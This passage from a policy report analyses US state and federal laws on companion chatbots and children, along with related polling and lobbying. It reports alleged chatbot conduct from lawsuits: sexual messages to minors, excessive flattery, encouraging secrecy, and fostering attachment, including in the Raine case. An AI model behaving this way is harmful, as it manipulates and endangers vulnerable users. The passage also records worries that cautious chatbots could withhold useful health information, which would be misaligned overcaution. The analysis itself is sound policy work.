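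The personal stories made both dangers feel closer to people's own lives than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). They also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was so small that it could be due to chance.

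The researchers think people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own medical predicament that they stopped thinking about funding as a policy issue. Among participants who said what hadn't worked, one in eight made a similar complaint.

Chatbot regulation resembles both subjects. Most people know little about how it would work, so a story about a child could change their views of particular rules. But nearly everyone already agrees that children need protection, so the story may only confirm what they think.

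Researchers could test this now by randomly assigning people to read a report on one family, a report on how often children meet harmful replies, or a report that combines the two. Participants would then divide 100 points of responsibility among the parents, the child, the company and the government, and say whether they support a rule with real drawbacks, such as banning under-16s from all companion chatbots. If Iyengar's pattern holds, readers of the family's story would give the parents more points than readers of the statistics would.

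### Whether support lasts and whether it wins votes

A story that raises support for a day may not matter by the time a bill reaches a vote. The experiments on risk articles, energy and personal stories all measured opinions immediately, so they can't show how long the effects last. Only repeated polls with large samples can show that.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated daily survey of whether Americans support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, the survey had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. That is about 11 people a day, far too few to show how opinion changed on the day of a lawsuit. A month's answers, around 340, would have a margin of error of about five points, so the survey could reveal a large and lasting change after a famous case but would miss a small or brief one. It also measures support for developing AI, which a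 person can favor while wanting strict rules on chatbots for children.

People can also favor rules that matter very little to them. When Gallup asked Americans an open-ended question in February 2026 about the country's most important problem, 29% named government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation (*Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns*, 2026). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks AI 29th among 39 issues, though no other issue had gained more importance over the previous year.

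That gain may come more from worry about jobs than from stories about monsters or predators. Blue Rose, which tests messages for Democrats, reports that 79% of Americans worried that government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. It also tested how more than 1,000 political videos affected support for Democrats, and videos with a populist message about AI did better than those on other topics. The firm's example makes a frightening prediction that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing. The result shows that alarm about AI can help a party when it comes with a plan, but it does not show that fear alone wins votes.

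The congressional elections of November 2026 suggest that "a mandate," the Institute for Family Studies' term for its 90% figure, is too strong. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economics. AI did come up through the issue of data centers, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building them in their community. But someone can oppose a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no view on companion chatbots.

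Polls about hypothetical candidates overstate how much AI affects people's votes. In a January 2024 survey listed by Public Citizen, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. In a real election, that candidate also has a party, a record and a position on taxes, any of which may matter more to those voters.

Support for regulation can still matter when the issue is a low priority for voters. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials have more influence over the result, which on AI usually favors the companies. But a legislator who proposes to stop chatbots from sending sexual messages to children has little to fear from voters, since nine in ten agree and hardly anyone would campaign against it. Voters put much less pressure on that legislator over details such as who must prove their age and which products the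 rule covers.

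## Which harms the new chatbot laws cover

American legislators have mostly acted on the harms that appear in lawsuits and news stories about children: suicide, sexual conversations and emotional attachment. They have done much less about privacy, wrong answers and adults who come to depend on a chatbot.

JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. The bills typically require chatbots to disclose at regular intervals that they aren't human, to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, and not to pose as licensed medical professionals. For minors, many also limit sexual content and manipulative design. Many exempt customer service bots, smart speakers and video game characters.

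At least seven states modeled proposals on one California law, SB 243, so the bills aren't 100 independent judgments about which harms matter. A harm that SB 243's sponsors left out could easily be missing from those proposals too.

### Two states and a federal bill

*Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) announced the package that included SB 243. The law requires a company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing text about suicide or self-harm. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also keep sexually explicit material from them, tell them that the chatbot is a machine, and suggest a break every three hours.

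California went much further with SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against the risks they find. By default, a child gets at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no lasting memory of earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior, including simulated romantic interest, excessive flattery, claims to be conscious and encouragement to hide chatbot use.

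Independent auditors must start checking companies' compliance by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption could cover many specialist companion apps, which may need audits most. JCOTS cites a study that simulated teenagers in crisis on 25 popular chatbots and found significantly fewer safeguards on companion products than on general assistants.

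Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, apparently before the replacement rules begin. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new protections don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, for six months companies will have no duty under either statute to keep sexual material from minors or remind them to take breaks.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a broader law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any AI system that converses in ordinary language, not just products marketed as companions. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Some, such as sexually explicit text and encouragement of secrecy, closely match the documented cases. Others could prohibit harmless uses. For example, a chatbot may not present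 itself to a minor as a human character, real or fictional, which could rule out a history lesson in which it answers as Abraham Lincoln.

In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says several categories are vague or undefined, which could complicate enforcement. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026), written for a technology trade group, makes a similar objection and asks legislators to cover only children under 13. That limit would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

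One of New York's rules, which bars a chatbot from using anything a minor revealed about their mental health more than 12 hours earlier, might make the chatbot less safe. The rule stops a chatbot from using old confidences to deepen a child's attachment. But it might also make a company hesitate to check earlier messages for signs that a teenager is getting worse. In the Raine case, flagged messages allegedly showed such a decline over several months. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

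US Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the bill would also require age verification for all chatbot users and set criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offense for sexually explicit content involving minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate still had to vote on it. At the end of November, companies had no specific federal duty to test their chatbots for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

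The House passed a milder package, the KIDS Act, in June. It would require chatbots used by minors to disclose that they are machines, provide crisis resources and give break reminders. Several senators have called it "toothless," and a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### The provisions sorted by harm

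| Harm or safeguard | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) | New York (2026) | GUARD Act (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Barred for known minors | Obscene material and simulated romance barred for minors | Barred for minors | Criminal penalties if minors are involved |
| Suicide and self-harm | Crisis protocol for all users | Added crisis measures for minors | No promotion or help for minors | Criminal penalties for urging minors to self-harm |
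| Disclosure that the user is talking to a machine | Required for known minors and anyone likely to be misled | Repeated notices to minors | No suggestion to minors that it is human | Required for all users |
| Age checks | No major provision | Age signal from a device or app store, or child protections for everyone | Required before a company offers the 12 features | Required for all users |
| Manipulation | Break reminders for known minors | Limits on flattery, secrecy, time and notifications | Limits on flattery, secrecy and emotional appeals | Ban on companions for minors |
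| Privacy | No major provision | Limits on selling minors' data and using it for advertising | Limits on using minors' older personal information | No major provision |
| Wrong advice | No major provision | No diagnosis or treatment of minors by unregulated products | No implied professional relationship with minors | No posing as a licensed professional |
| Adult dependence | No major provision | No major provision | No major provision | No major provision |

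Privacy is a minor subject in these laws, although it is one of the public's main worries about AI. Age checks can make the problem worse, because a company may have to collect more data to learn which users are children. To limit this, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the data after the check.

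The rules on wrong advice mostly cover false credentials. A chatbot that claims to be a doctor may break the law, but one that recommends a dangerously wrong dose without claiming any credentials may not. Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, so errors could affect far more people than romantic role-play does. But a general accuracy rule would be very hard to write, and people harmed by bad advice may be able to sue under older consumer protection or negligence laws.

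Adults get the least protection. Besides the suicide protocol in California's SB 243, a 2025 New York law protects them by requiring companion chatbots to remind users, at least once a day and every three hours in long conversations, that they aren't talking to a human. Virginia's SB 796 would have required companies to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk, but the legislature sent it to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study.

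Legislators have a legal reason to focus on minors, since American courts allow more restrictions on what children may see. But JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults too. It recommends that chatbots flatter little and avoid romance by default for every user, which would protect people who never chose an intimate chatbot. Adults who want one could change the settings.

### Stories, lobbying and social media

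There is direct evidence that sponsors had the stories in mind. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who co-authored Adam's Law, said she had heard "devastating stories from parents" (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, another co-author, called Raine's case "a warning" and not "an edge case." *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says the law's authors worked with families throughout the process and quotes Raine's parents in support of the law.

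Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the GUARD Act vote from the room, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that Hawley shared families' testimonials and described the bill as a response to chatbots that groomed children and drove them to suicide. In an earlier release, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), his office promised protection from "predatory AI chatbots."

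New York acknowledges the news media's influence most plainly. In its explanation of the 2025 law, the State Senate gives "recent news stories" about the consequences of companion chatbots as one reason for acting.

These statements show how legislators justified the laws, not necessarily why they passed them. A sponsor has good reason to mention a child's death even if the bill would have passed anyway. The Raine case can't explain why California began work on SB 243, because legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, three months before Raine died, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Megan Garcia had already sued by then, so her story may have played a part.

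The focus on children also has a less emotional explanation. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of that exemption. A legislator who worried equally about adults would still have had reason to write a bill about children.

Regret over social media also influenced the laws. Padilla said he wanted to prevent "another repeat of the social media disaster," and Hochul presented New York's law as building on the state's restrictions on addictive feeds, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. On the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, he signed a bill that requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

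Technology companies have influenced the laws too. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators accepted industry requests, including the exemptions for smart speakers and video games. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google helped write state chatbot laws that year while pushing for loopholes. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, but the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The families' stories probably help explain why legislators acted, but lobbying better explains which products they exempted.

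### Borrowed rules or a duty of care

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, accepts that recent suicides show a need for chatbot rules. But its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that legislators are reusing bad ideas from social media laws, especially age verification and talk of "addiction." Age checks reduce adults' privacy, and children can evade time limits by opening another account. ITIF also considers it misleading to compare chatbots with cigarettes, because all cigarettes contain the same dangerous chemicals while chatbots differ from one another. It prefers parental controls, lessons in how AI works, and crisis referrals for suicidal children.

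The objection to age checks is strong against the GUARD Act because the law would affect every adult user. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) adds that the law would not let parents consent to their child's use of a companion, and that the ban would probably violate the First Amendment. The objection is weaker against Adam's Law. ITIF wants to let parents mark a device as a child's once, so apps can check for the mark. California's system also relies on a signal from the device or app store, although ITIF's version would be optional.

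The dispute about addiction is partly about whether the word applies. A child who loses sleep to a chatbot may benefit from a time limit whether or not doctors call the habit an addiction. ITIF is least convincing on flattery. It argues against a ban by citing a study in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice. But people worry about flattery precisely because users like it enough to accept bad advice.

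Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary safeguards, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer of them. A general duty would also cover harms that legislators had not thought to list.

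ITIF responds that the duty is too vague for anyone to be sure what it requires. It expects expensive, frivolous lawsuits and fears that cautious companies would withhold useful information about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Techdirt made a similar prediction about California's suicide protocol.

Adam's Law is a compromise between the two positions. Companies must look for any reasonably foreseeable harm in several broad categories, and public prosecutors can sue if they don't. Families can sue only over more specific duties, such as the crisis protocol, the default settings and the 14 prohibited behaviors. This should reduce speculative lawsuits, but a family whose child suffered an unlisted harm might have no claim under Adam's Law.

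### How well the rules fit the documented cases

The most common rule, that a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human, is aimed at a predator in disguise. It does little about the documented harm, because children who use companion chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine. In the "Mafia Husband" case, the girl's mother was the one who mistook the chatbot for a human.

Adam's Law and New York's law come much closer to addressing what happened. Both cover secrecy, flattery and pretended relationships, which appear in the British mother's account and in the tests of Character.AI. California's default against push notifications covers some of the messages urging users to return, but perhaps not emails like the ones H found in her daughter's inbox. These rules also apply no matter who wrote the character, so a company can't excuse a sexual reply by blaming the user who invented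 "Mafia Husband."

Whether the law fits Adam Raine's own case is less certain. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the weaker text of the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. Otherwise, it must try to notify a parent only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. A company could therefore offer a teenager in Raine's position a crisis line without notifying his parents.

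Adam's Law, named after a boy who used ChatGPT, may also not cover every general assistant. It uses California's existing definition of a companion chatbot, and JCOTS warns that the exemptions in the state's earlier law might exclude mainstream chatbot providers. Lecher expects OpenAI to be among the companies that could face liability, but if a court disagreed, the law would not apply to ChatGPT.
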